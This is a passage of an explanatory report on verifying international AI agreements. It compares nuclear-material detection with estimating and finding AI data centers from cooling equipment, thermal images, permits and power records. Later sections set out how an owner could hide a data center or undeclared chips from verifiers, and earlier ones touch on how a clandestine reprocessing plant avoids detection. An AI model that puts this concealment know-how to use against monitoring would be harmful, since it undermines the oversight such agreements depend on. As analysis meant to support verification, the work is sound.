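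The faster a hidden plant works, the more likely its gas is to exceed the threshold. Suppose a wind of 5 metres a second has spread the gas into a plume 25 kilometres wide and 1 kilometre deep, so that 125 million cubic metres of air pass a station each second. A plant extracting 8 kilograms of plutonium a week would add about 1.5 becquerels to each cubic metre, ten times the threshold. A plant that took a year to extract the same amount would add 0.03, a fifth of the threshold, if it released the gas steadily.

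Since nobody would know where to put the stations, Schoeppner considers taking air samples at random places instead. In an area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of China, 50 samples a day would give a 90 percent chance of detecting significant reprocessing. For plants that separate only one or two bombs' worth a year, the chance falls to about 50 percent. Raising it back to 90 percent would take about 150 samples a day, since three batches of 50 that each miss half the time would all miss about one time in eight.

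A plant could trap 99 percent or more of its krypton by cooling the exhaust until the gas liquefies. But ozone can build up in the equipment and explode, and no plant is believed to use the method routinely. Someone building a secret plant in a hurry would probably skip it. Schoeppner describes a design for a crude plant in a converted industrial building, with tanks from a dairy or winery, that would take four to six months to build. From above, it would look like any other factory, so krypton might be the only sign that an outsider could measure.

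### Heat from reactors

A reactor is much harder to hide. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) estimates that making 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs, takes a reactor that produces about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. Cooling it with river water that warms by 10°C would take about 6 tonnes of water a second. The report concludes that a state could not in practice hide such a reactor, because infrared sensors on satellites would detect its waste heat.

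That argument applies only once the reactor is running. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar in Syria, which American officials later identified as a nearly finished plutonium reactor. The builders had hidden its shape behind extra walls and a false roof, and the reactor had not yet given off any heat.

American satellites detected the construction of a small reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea, at an early stage. In 1986, steam from its cooling tower confirmed that it had started operating. North Korea demolished the tower in 2008 and later cooled the reactor with river water, so analysts now have to look for warm water at the outlet.

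Thermal cameras can help detect bomb-material production because they record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a project that began when a British company launched the first commercial high-resolution thermal satellite in 2023. The researchers combined its images with ordinary photographs and public information, and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating.

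A thermal image can show that a reactor is warm on one day, but plutonium output depends on power and running time. To calculate power from cooling water, an analyst needs both the rise in temperature and the flow. The image gives only the surface temperature, and if the flow estimate is off by a factor of two, the power estimate will be too. One image also doesn't show whether the reactor ran for the rest of the month. Satellites can revisit a known reactor, but searching a whole country for an unknown one is harder. According to Stanford HAI, commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometres a day, while one analyst can review about 100.

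### Why enrichment needed so much power

Electricity use offered a way to estimate uranium production. In gaseous diffusion, the method that the first five nuclear powers used, compressors force uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and move about 0.4 percent faster, so slightly more of them get through. Even if every barrier achieved the full 0.4 percent, the gas would need about 1,700 passes to go from 0.7 percent uranium-235 to 90 percent. Real plants had thousands of stages, and each one needed compressors to push the gas through.

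Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Making P kilograms of product from F kilograms of feed, with W kilograms of waste left over, takes

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

where p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. One kilogram of 90 percent uranium requires 218 kilograms of natural uranium if the waste keeps 0.3 percent, and the formula gives 193 units. The National Research Council uses 200, which makes 5,000 units for a 25-kilogram bomb quantity. A diffusion plant needs roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each unit, so an outsider who knows its power supply can estimate how much it could produce.

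### The photograph in *Ogonëk*

American analysts badly wanted pictures of the Soviet plants for this purpose. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, the CIA's Henry Lowenhaupt recalls promoting a plan to fly a B-25 bomber from Iran over the Urals and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. The State Department refused in December 1949. Nine years later, he and a colleague found a substitute for such pictures in a magazine.

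*The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's article for the CIA's classified journal, describes a photograph that Charles Reeves showed him from the July 1958 issue of *Ogonëk*, a Soviet illustrated weekly. The photograph was of the Sverdlovsk control room of the Urals power network, with a wall diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations. Reeves, who had run a similar control room in Boston, had the job of finding out how much power reached three atomic sites: the plutonium complex at Kyshtym, the diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the picture cut off the edges of the diagram.

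Reeves first recognized the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm, because a Soviet trade journal had published the layout of its transmission lines. The Soviet press had also reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a substation near Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the south. He followed these lines on the board to identify the stations at their ends. He then checked whether certain dots stood for generators. One station had eight dots and another had five, which matched the number of generators a British delegation had seen at each in 1957.

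Some power lines ran off the edge of the photograph. A Soviet anniversary book reported the opening of 102 miles of line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk", but when Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway, he reached only Verkh Neyvinsk, where the diffusion plant was. Pictures from American balloons drifting over the Urals showed the routes of other lines, and a copy of the *Ogonëk* photograph with more of its top edge showed a substation at the plant. By Reeves's count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 delegation reports, 11 accounts from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

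In April 1959 he estimated that the diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts of power, give or take 15 percent, about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. His figure for Kyshtym was 150 megawatts, give or take 30 percent, and the unidentified complex apparently used up to 100. That July a U-2 photographed Verkh Neyvinsk, and a detailed study of the pictures found his figure for the plant about 10 percent too high. The study gave a better estimate than his, but it too was based on photographs, not on metered power use. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so that figure went unchecked. The unidentified complex turned out to make and store nuclear weapons.

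If each separative work unit (SWU) took 2,500 kilowatt-hours, 1,000 megawatts would supply about 3.5 million SWU a year, enough to make 90 percent enriched uranium for some 700 bombs containing 25 kilograms each. The true output was probably lower, because Soviet machines of the 1950s may have needed more power and the plant did not have to enrich everything to 90 percent. Power use was a poorer guide to output at Kyshtym, where much of the electricity would have driven pumps and plutonium output depended on the reactor's heat.

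Reeves already knew where the atomic sites were. A CIA study of aerial and satellite photographs estimated that the Urals had about 6,500 megawatts of generating capacity, so the diffusion plant took roughly a seventh of it. A load that large is hard to hide, but it isn't necessarily nuclear. The large power station at Kamensk, on the same diagram, mainly supplied an aluminium plant. Someone estimating a known data center's capacity from its power supply would reason much as Reeves did.

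Seeing a plant from above also left doubt about when it would start producing. American intelligence identified China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first nuclear test in October 1964, according to the National Research Council. Analysts underestimated the plant's capacity and did not expect it to produce weapon-grade uranium before 1965, but China's first bomb used uranium from Lanzhou.

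### Centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride in a tall, narrow cylinder, which drives the heavier molecules towards the wall. One machine separates the two kinds of uranium far better than one diffusion barrier does, so the gas needs tens of stages instead of thousands. The rotor turns in a vacuum and loses little energy to friction. The National Research Council gives 50 kilowatt-hours for each SWU, about one-fiftieth of the figure for diffusion:

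| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for one SWU | About 2,500 kilowatt-hours | About 50 kilowatt-hours |
| Electricity for 25 kilograms of bomb uranium | 12.5 million kilowatt-hours | 250,000 kilowatt-hours |
| Steady power for ten times that amount a year | 14 megawatts | 0.3 megawatts |

Making enough material for ten bombs a year would take about 10,000 centrifuges of a modest design and about 10,000 square metres of floor space. Many commercial buildings are as large and use as much power. All the electricity ends up as heat, so the plant's thermal signature shrinks by the same factor of fifty. The Soviet Union began installing centrifuges on a large scale at Verkh Neyvinsk in the 1960s. After that, anyone using Reeves's method with the diffusion figure would have underestimated how much the site could make.

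American intelligence had missed a change of process before. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes how the CIA knew that the Soviet Union could make heavy water, which some plutonium reactors need, on a large scale. The agency did not know that the Soviet Union had chosen the quicker route of a graphite reactor for its first plutonium. Any threshold for power use carries the same risk, because a more efficient machine lets a larger programme stay below it.

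### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Iran built centrifuge halls in secret at two sites, and there is no public evidence that power use or emissions exposed either. In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at Natanz at a press conference in Washington and called it a nuclear fuel plant. Commercial satellite pictures showed large halls under construction below ground. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, identified the site as a centrifuge plant. The pictures showed the site's location and size, but identifying its purpose required other evidence.

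Fordow is inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, and four days later the American, French and British leaders announced that their intelligence services had been following it for years. Iran had designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges. By the National Research Council's figures, that many would use only about 90 kilowatts. Iran's older machines probably needed more, but ventilation and lighting for the tunnels could still have used as much power as the centrifuges.

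Once inspectors were inside, they found traces quickly by wiping surfaces with cloth or filter paper and measuring the isotopes in single particles. In 2003 an IAEA spokeswoman told RFE/RL that the agency had found enriched uranium at Natanz this way, and that such traces can last for decades. Later evidence tended to support Iran's explanation that most of the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported second-hand parts, so identifying the material did not show who had enriched it. At Fordow, samples from January 2023 contained particles of up to 83.7 percent uranium-235, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Iran said that unintended fluctuations might have caused them.

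### Sampling the air for hidden plants

In 1999 specialists from 26 IAEA member states examined whether air sampling could find undeclared plants. They imagined a network of 26 stations in the Middle East and an area of a million square kilometres. They then narrowed the search to the 15 percent that was close enough to roads, power lines and towns to support a secret plant.

The National Research Council reports that krypton from a small reprocessing plant would be detectable more than 100 kilometres downwind. Over 85 percent of the search area, the network's stations would have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting one or more of the weekly releases. The study assumed that the operators did not trap their krypton.

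A centrifuge plant making 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year might release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even at the higher figure, the same 26 stations covered only 2 percent of the search area, or about 3,000 square kilometres. On average, each station covered an area equal to a circle about 6 kilometres in radius. The study based these releases on existing commercial plants, and a careless operator could leak more. The National Research Council concluded that air sampling could be used to search for enrichment only over small regions, such as the Korean peninsula. The IAEA's inspection rules have allowed for wide-area sampling since 1997, but its governing board must approve the procedures first.

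Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, suggested looking for the chemical plants that make uranium hexafluoride, the gas centrifuges need, because these plants probably leak more than the centrifuges do. Escaping gas reacts with moisture in the air to form particles of uranyl fluoride, which could drift to a sampler. But this uranium is not yet enriched, so the particles have the same mix of uranium isotopes as ordinary soil. The National Research Council had warned that such compounds soon turn into ones that occur naturally, after which only an unnatural mix of isotopes would distinguish them. Kemp's method therefore works only if the particles reach a filter before they change, and he had little emissions data for calculating how many would.

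Eight years later, Kemp's *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting secret weapon programmes from their traces in the environment. He blamed cost, the limits of detectors, uncertainty about the signals and the ease of simple countermeasures. He thought research could improve the odds, but expected countermeasures to make verification depend on other methods in the long run.

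## What a data center shows from the outside

A centrifuge plant that makes uranium for ten bombs a year can run on about 0.3 megawatts. The largest AI data centers need more than a thousand times as much, and nearly all of it leaves the buildings as heat. Analysts can estimate a site's size from its outdoor cooling equipment, but so far they have done so only for sites that nobody was trying to hide.

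### How the heat gets out

Chips compute by switching small electric currents on and off, and the circuits turn the energy of those currents into heat. Some of the electricity drives fans and pumps or makes light in the data cables, but that energy also ends up as heat. A data center that draws 100 megawatts therefore has to get rid of 100 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs.

AI chips are harder to cool because operators pack them closely so that they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the growth of AI, reports in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a standard Nvidia cabinet a little over two metres tall holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry that much heat out of so small a space, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips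 and passes the heat to water, which flows out of the computer rooms through pipes.

Operators usually release the heat outdoors in one of two ways. In a cooling tower, some of the warm water evaporates and cools the rest. Removing 100 megawatts by evaporation alone takes about 41 litres of water a second, or 3,500 tonnes a day. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator and blows outside air over hot coils. If the air warms by 10°C, removing 100 megawatts takes more than 8,000 cubic metres of air a second, so chillers stand in long rows with dozens of fans each. Both kinds of equipment must be open to the atmosphere, so they are hard to hide.

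A large data center also needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the power from the grid, and rows of diesel generators in case that power fails. A few sites have their own natural gas turbines. Warehouses and factories can look much like data centers from above, but they rarely have cooling units, generators and a substation together.

### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

*IT power* is the electricity that the computing equipment can use, including chips, servers, storage and network switches. *Facility power* also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply, and is typically about 1.3 times IT power. Both terms usually refer to capacity, which is more than a site uses on an average day.

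Because companies use different chips, analysts convert computing capacity to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. The total is the chips' maximum speed, whatever they are actually doing.

Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimated the IT power that 100,000 H100 chips need. Each chip uses 700 watts, and its share of the rest of the server adds about 575 watts, so the servers alone need 127.5 megawatts. Storage, switches and other equipment add about a tenth, and Patel and Nishball put the total at about 150 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 139 megawatts for the same number of H100-equivalents at a data center in Memphis. These two estimates give a range of about 140 to 150 megawatts of IT power, or up to 210 megawatts for the whole facility if cooling and losses add 40 percent.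 *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify AI agreements, uses a round figure of one kilowatt per chip, which would give only 100 megawatts, less than Patel and Nishball's figure for the servers alone.

In the units used for bombs, a 100-megawatt site releases a kiloton of energy in

4.184 × 10¹² joules / 10⁸ watts = 41,840 seconds,

or about 11.6 hours. A bomb releases the same energy at least 40 billion times faster. A data center sends out no such pulse, so seismometers and microbarometers have nothing to detect.

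Even the heat is modest when averaged over the site. OpenAI's Stargate data center at Abilene, Texas, occupies about 3.5 square kilometres and can draw nearly 1,200 megawatts. That is about 340 watts per square metre, roughly a third of what the midday sun delivers. The heat stands out only where the fans and coils concentrate it, and most analysts look for the fans themselves.

### From fans to chips

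Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched a public database with 13 large American sites. To find sites, the analysts start with company announcements, news reports, permits and older databases. For example, they learned of new Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a newspaper report. In satellite pictures of Madison County they found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings there from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

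To measure a site, they obtain images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, identify the type of cooling, and count the units and their fans. They have compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so they can estimate how much heat a unit removes from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then gives two formulas:

IT power = capacity of one unit × number of units / cooling overhead

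facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the outdoor units also remove from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Without better information, the analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to 212 megawatts by a standard industry conversion. The two cooling figures agree closely, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at only 79 megawatts. Operators often install spare cooling and size it for the hottest days, which may explain part of the gap. A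 correct count of towers can therefore still leave the computers' power uncertain.

The analysts know their model is rough. Depending on how operators run a cooling unit, its true capacity could be half or twice the estimate. Where the analysts could compare the model's estimate with another figure, such as one calculated from the number of chips, the estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because they had adjusted it to fit those figures. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that is a range of about 70 to 140 megawatts.

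Misreading the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Published figures can also differ widely for a site the analysts have studied closely. One version of Epoch AI's overview page lists the IT power of Colossus 2, another Memphis data center, as 1,246 megawatts, and a different version lists 946, about a quarter less.

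The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power of one chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server, the network and the storage. Since the analysts seldom know which chips are inside, they usually infer the type from records of what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess matters a great deal because newer chips do far more with each watt. Omaha illustrates this well, because Epoch AI gives every building there the same IT power:

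| Building at Omaha | Opening date, actual or forecast | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 |

If the forecasts hold, the fifth building will have ten times the computing capacity of the first but need no more power. Analysts who estimated uranium production from electricity use had the same problem with centrifuges. An agreement that capped megawatts would allow more computing every year unless governments kept lowering the cap.

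### Abilene, building by building

The construction company Crusoe built eight buildings at Abilene. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists each building at 103 megawatts of IT power. The chips in the first building use about 1,200 watts each, so the formula gives 103,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74), or about 49,000 chips. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the building has about 125,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 127,000 that Epoch AI lists.

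The analysts had six estimates of facility power, including company reports and their own calculations from the cooling equipment and the chips. These ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts a building, and the analysts chose 147. Air-quality permits are a useful check at many sites. Diesel generators pollute, so companies have to declare how many they will install and how large they are. But permits record plans, which change, and the largest sites increasingly have much less backup power than they would need to run at full load.

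The analysts then worked out when each building opened:

| Date | Evidence | Buildings judged to be running | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 looked finished, with cars neatly parked, while trucks and building equipment still stood at Building 2 | 1 | 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | Completion date in a Texas state filing; a January image agreed | 2 | 206 MW |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March, but an Oracle statement in April implied that only two were running | 4 | 412 MW |
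| 10 September 2026 | Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW | 6 | 618 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | Estimate from how long Building 3 took | 8 | 824 MW |

Satellite images gave good dates for the construction work, starting with land clearing in May 2024, but poorer dates for the start of computing, because a building can look complete for months while workers install and test the machines inside. For Buildings 3 and 4, the analysts added a month to the date of Oracle's statement. The last row is an extrapolation, since Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings.

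Oracle's 618 megawatts is exactly six times the 103 megawatts per building that Crusoe had already reported. This match mainly shows that the two companies' figures agree. The estimate from the cooling equipment is better evidence because it does not depend on the companies' statements.

Forecasts were less accurate than descriptions of what had already happened. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Abilene's facility power to pass one gigawatt in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, but the analysts counted only four running in July and six in September. Even so, outsiders could follow the site for 16 months before its first building opened, whereas the 1949 air patrols could learn of the Soviet bomb only after it had exploded.

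### When the pictures contradicted the companies

In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists, a research organization in Washington, tested how well ordinary satellite photographs could check companies' claims. The study examines two sites, one under construction and one in operation. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent evidence.

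The site under construction was at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center, which would be running by the third quarter of 2025. A free satellite image from the day before, with pixels ten metres wide, showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter, so work had begun, as Khazna had said. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in August the eastern end still had no steel on its foundations.

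FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". But a building still missing some of its foundations could hardly have had a complete frame 18 days later, and the later pictures remove most of the doubt. The same April announcement moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the pictures much better than the original schedule did.

The operating site was Colossus 1, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. In 2024 xAI obtained permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to FAS. Photographs taken from an aircraft in March 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and that July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. FAS thinks satellite images could also have revealed the permit breach, because they are sharp enough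 to count turbines.

FAS also estimated the site's power supply from its substations, much as Reeves did with the Urals network in 1959. The local utility had labelled one planned substation as 150 megawatts on a satellite picture. An unlabelled third substation looked about the same size, so FAS inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility's announcements supported this figure, although the labelled substation was supplying 142 megawatts. Counting the cooling units gave a much wider range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300 megawatts.

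Colossus 1 was also ready much faster than Abilene. Work began on 24 April 2024 in a disused Electrolux factory, and by Epoch AI's dates 100,000 H100-equivalents were running there on 2 September, just over four months later. The builders did not have to clear land or build a roof, two signs analysts use to follow construction, so most of the warning came from the cooling and power equipment.

There was a larger contradiction at Colossus 2, which Musk announced in January 2026 had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's analysts had counted the cooling units in a satellite image and found enough for only about 350 megawatts. Cooling units remove more heat in cold weather, so a winter count may understate what a site can run. But that could hardly explain a threefold gap, and Musk was more likely describing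 plans or installed chips.

The analysts sometimes have no independent figure to check a company's against. For October 2025, Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2 at 239 megawatts, which is the company's own figure of 210 megawatts for the chip servers plus the analysts' usual 14 percent for other equipment. The satellite image was consistent with the company's figure, but this is weaker support than an estimate made without knowing that figure.

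### Seeing the heat itself

Counting a site's cooling fans gives the maximum power it could use. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, and a finished building with its computers switched off looks the same in a photograph as one at full load. Thermal cameras could help, because chillers and transformers warm up when running.

The evidence from space that heat reveals activity comes largely from SatVu, a British company that operates thermal satellites and sells their images. SatVu (2025) released an image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 metres wide. The company says the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and makes clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The site was a bitcoin mine, where computers race to solve numerical puzzles for payment in digital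 currency. The image supports the claim, since a bitcoin mine turns its electricity into heat as an AI data center does. But SatVu published no power readings from the site, so readers can't check how closely the heat matched the load.

SatVu described the picture as "near-real-time", but it was probably about two years old. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, the company's first satellite stopped working in December 2023, and its second was not launched until March 2026. The first images published from the second satellite, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), showed energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia, but no data centers.

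At 3.5 metres a pixel, the camera can pick out a row of chillers, but one of Omaha's 5.5-metre fans would cover only about two pixels. Converting brightness into megawatts is harder because the second satellite records infrared in a single band, at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that scientists measure the true temperature of the sea surface by comparing two bands at longer wavelengths, which lets them correct for water vapour in the air. An uncorrected image can still show that one chiller is warmer than its neighbour, so it is better suited to telling active equipment from idle than to measuring how hard the equipment is working.

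Repeated pictures would give analysts more evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures through the day because its chips run and need cooling constantly. Most buildings warm up and cool down with the sun. The idea is reasonable, but nobody has yet published a test of it on known data centers and ordinary buildings.

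Drones get closer and have already corrected one record of a working data center. SynMax, an American company that sells data on energy sites, flew a thermal camera over a data center at Vineland, New Jersey, on 9 March 2026. A 50-megawatt hall there had been recorded as operational since October 2025, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that it gave off no heat consistent with running equipment. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that the same method confirmed that Abilene's first two buildings were working. SynMax has a commercial interest in the result too, but an owner or visitor could easily contradict a claim that a hall was cold. Its drones also need permission to fly nearby, which a government with something to hide would refuse.

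### Which sites the evidence covers

In November 2025 the 13 sites in Epoch AI's database held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of the computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 the database had grown to 96 sites, with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. Epoch AI estimated that day that the database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90 percent chance that the true share was between 30 and 79 percent. The range is wide because the world total is still uncertain.

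The data centers left out probably differ from those included. The analysts give priority to the largest sites and note that data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of AI computing. FAS studied only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings with none of the usual signs outside. Some large buildings also lack those signs. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

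Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments post permits online, companies brief investors and reporters visit construction projects. Five states, led by Texas, account for 36 of the 96 sites. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to correct the balance, and its list includes two in Malaysia, but permits are scarcer in many countries. Equipment also looks different from country to country. Substations in China often stand under a roof, and operators in the Gulf states may put them indoors because of the heat. Persistent cloud can hide a site for weeks. FAS doubts that analysts could find even a very large data center in photographs without already knowing roughly where it was.

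The outside of a building also shows little about who is using it. AI companies rent much of their capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret contracts. In May 2026 Anthropic, a rival of xAI, signed an agreement to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1 in Memphis. Satellite images taken the next day would have shown the same building, chillers and substations as before.

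## Finding a data center nobody has declared

Analysts knew roughly where to look for every site in the previous section from announcements, permits or news reports. An undeclared data center is one that its owner hides from the people who verify an agreement, so searchers would have to pick it out from all the other buildings in a country. Public records would not always help. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, some construction plans stay private even in the United States because state and local laws vary.

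### One classifier and four misses

Public estimates of how small a data center satellites can find rest largely on one experiment. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, reports that the program recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

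The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the experiment cannot show where in that range the program starts to fail. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the perfect score is based on. If there were ten, a program that finds only 74 percent of large sites would get all ten right about one time in twenty. If there were a hundred, the same reasoning would put the true rate at 97 percent or better.

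They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters more in a search than in a test on known sites. Suppose a country has ten hidden data centers among a million large buildings. A program that finds all ten but wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand would flag about 1,010 buildings, only ten of them hidden data centers. Inspectors could hardly visit them all. The sample also consisted of known sites, and a hidden one might look different.

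### What is left to see at each size

The table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten concluded an outsider could still notice as a site shrinks. They assume one kilowatt for each H100, which is too low, so a 10-megawatt site would hold closer to 7,000 of those chips than 10,000.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
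| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Hard to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Could escape |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Satellites fail; closer views and power records help a little | Would probably escape |
| 100 | 100 kW | Two to six small cooling units | Hardly detectable from outside | Would escape |

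The clue to a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents is cooling equipment that is unusually large for its building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, but removing their 10 megawatts of heat takes a row of tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant. A row of towers beside a small building would look odd, because in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. An owner could avoid this mismatch by putting the computers inside a large factory.

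Power companies could notice the site too, because it would draw 10 megawatts day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But many customers have steady loads of this size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, though the estimate probably leaves out many company-owned and Chinese ones. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock.

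The number of look-alikes grows quickly below that size. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs the kind of chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. About 3 percent of America's nearly six million commercial buildings, or some 180,000, have central chillers. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre shipping container, with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Similar units serve 43 percent of American commercial buildings, or about two and a half million.

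Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail than satellites can, but they show only the exterior, and the suspected state can close its airspace. Fans and compressors make the ground vibrate slightly, but a sensor would have to be close to the data center to detect this. Such sensors can therefore help confirm a suspicion, particularly about an underground site, but they can't find a site that nobody suspects yet. Intercepting communications would reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a computing job stays on the site's internal network.

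### How an owner could hide one

Koopmanschap and Barten list concealment among the questions they have not studied enough. They cite no trial in which one team hides a data center and another looks for it, similar to the exercise inspectors are running in Namibia with planted evidence. Their conclusions about hidden sites therefore rest on judgement, although the possible methods are easy to describe.

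An owner could generate the electricity on site so that no power company has a record of it, but the site would then give off more heat. A gas turbine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off 15 megawatts of heat for every 10 it supplies, and the computers then turn those 10 into heat. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that naval reactors can supply from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts, and that the United States has at least 100 of them. But a reactor supplying 100 megawatts of electricity produces about 300 megawatts of heat, and the National Research Council thought satellites would detect a plutonium reactor that produced 250.

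The owner could also use a publicly known data center. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, AI uses less than a fifth of data centers' electricity, so most of these buildings hold other computers, and outsiders would have no reason to suspect one of them. Chips could also go into an unreported room at a declared AI site. Inspectors could compare the power the declared chips should need with the power the site draws, but 5,000 extra H100s would add only about 6 megawatts to a 100-megawatt site. Estimates from satellite pictures are often wrong by more than that, so analysts relying on them would not notice the difference. Even with a meter, the comparison is difficult where old and new chips, or AI and ordinary computers, share a building.

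### Heat and sound from the seabed

The sea might seem a good place to lose heat unnoticed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser tested this by calculation in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, for sealed capsules holding 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The water above them warms by

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d),

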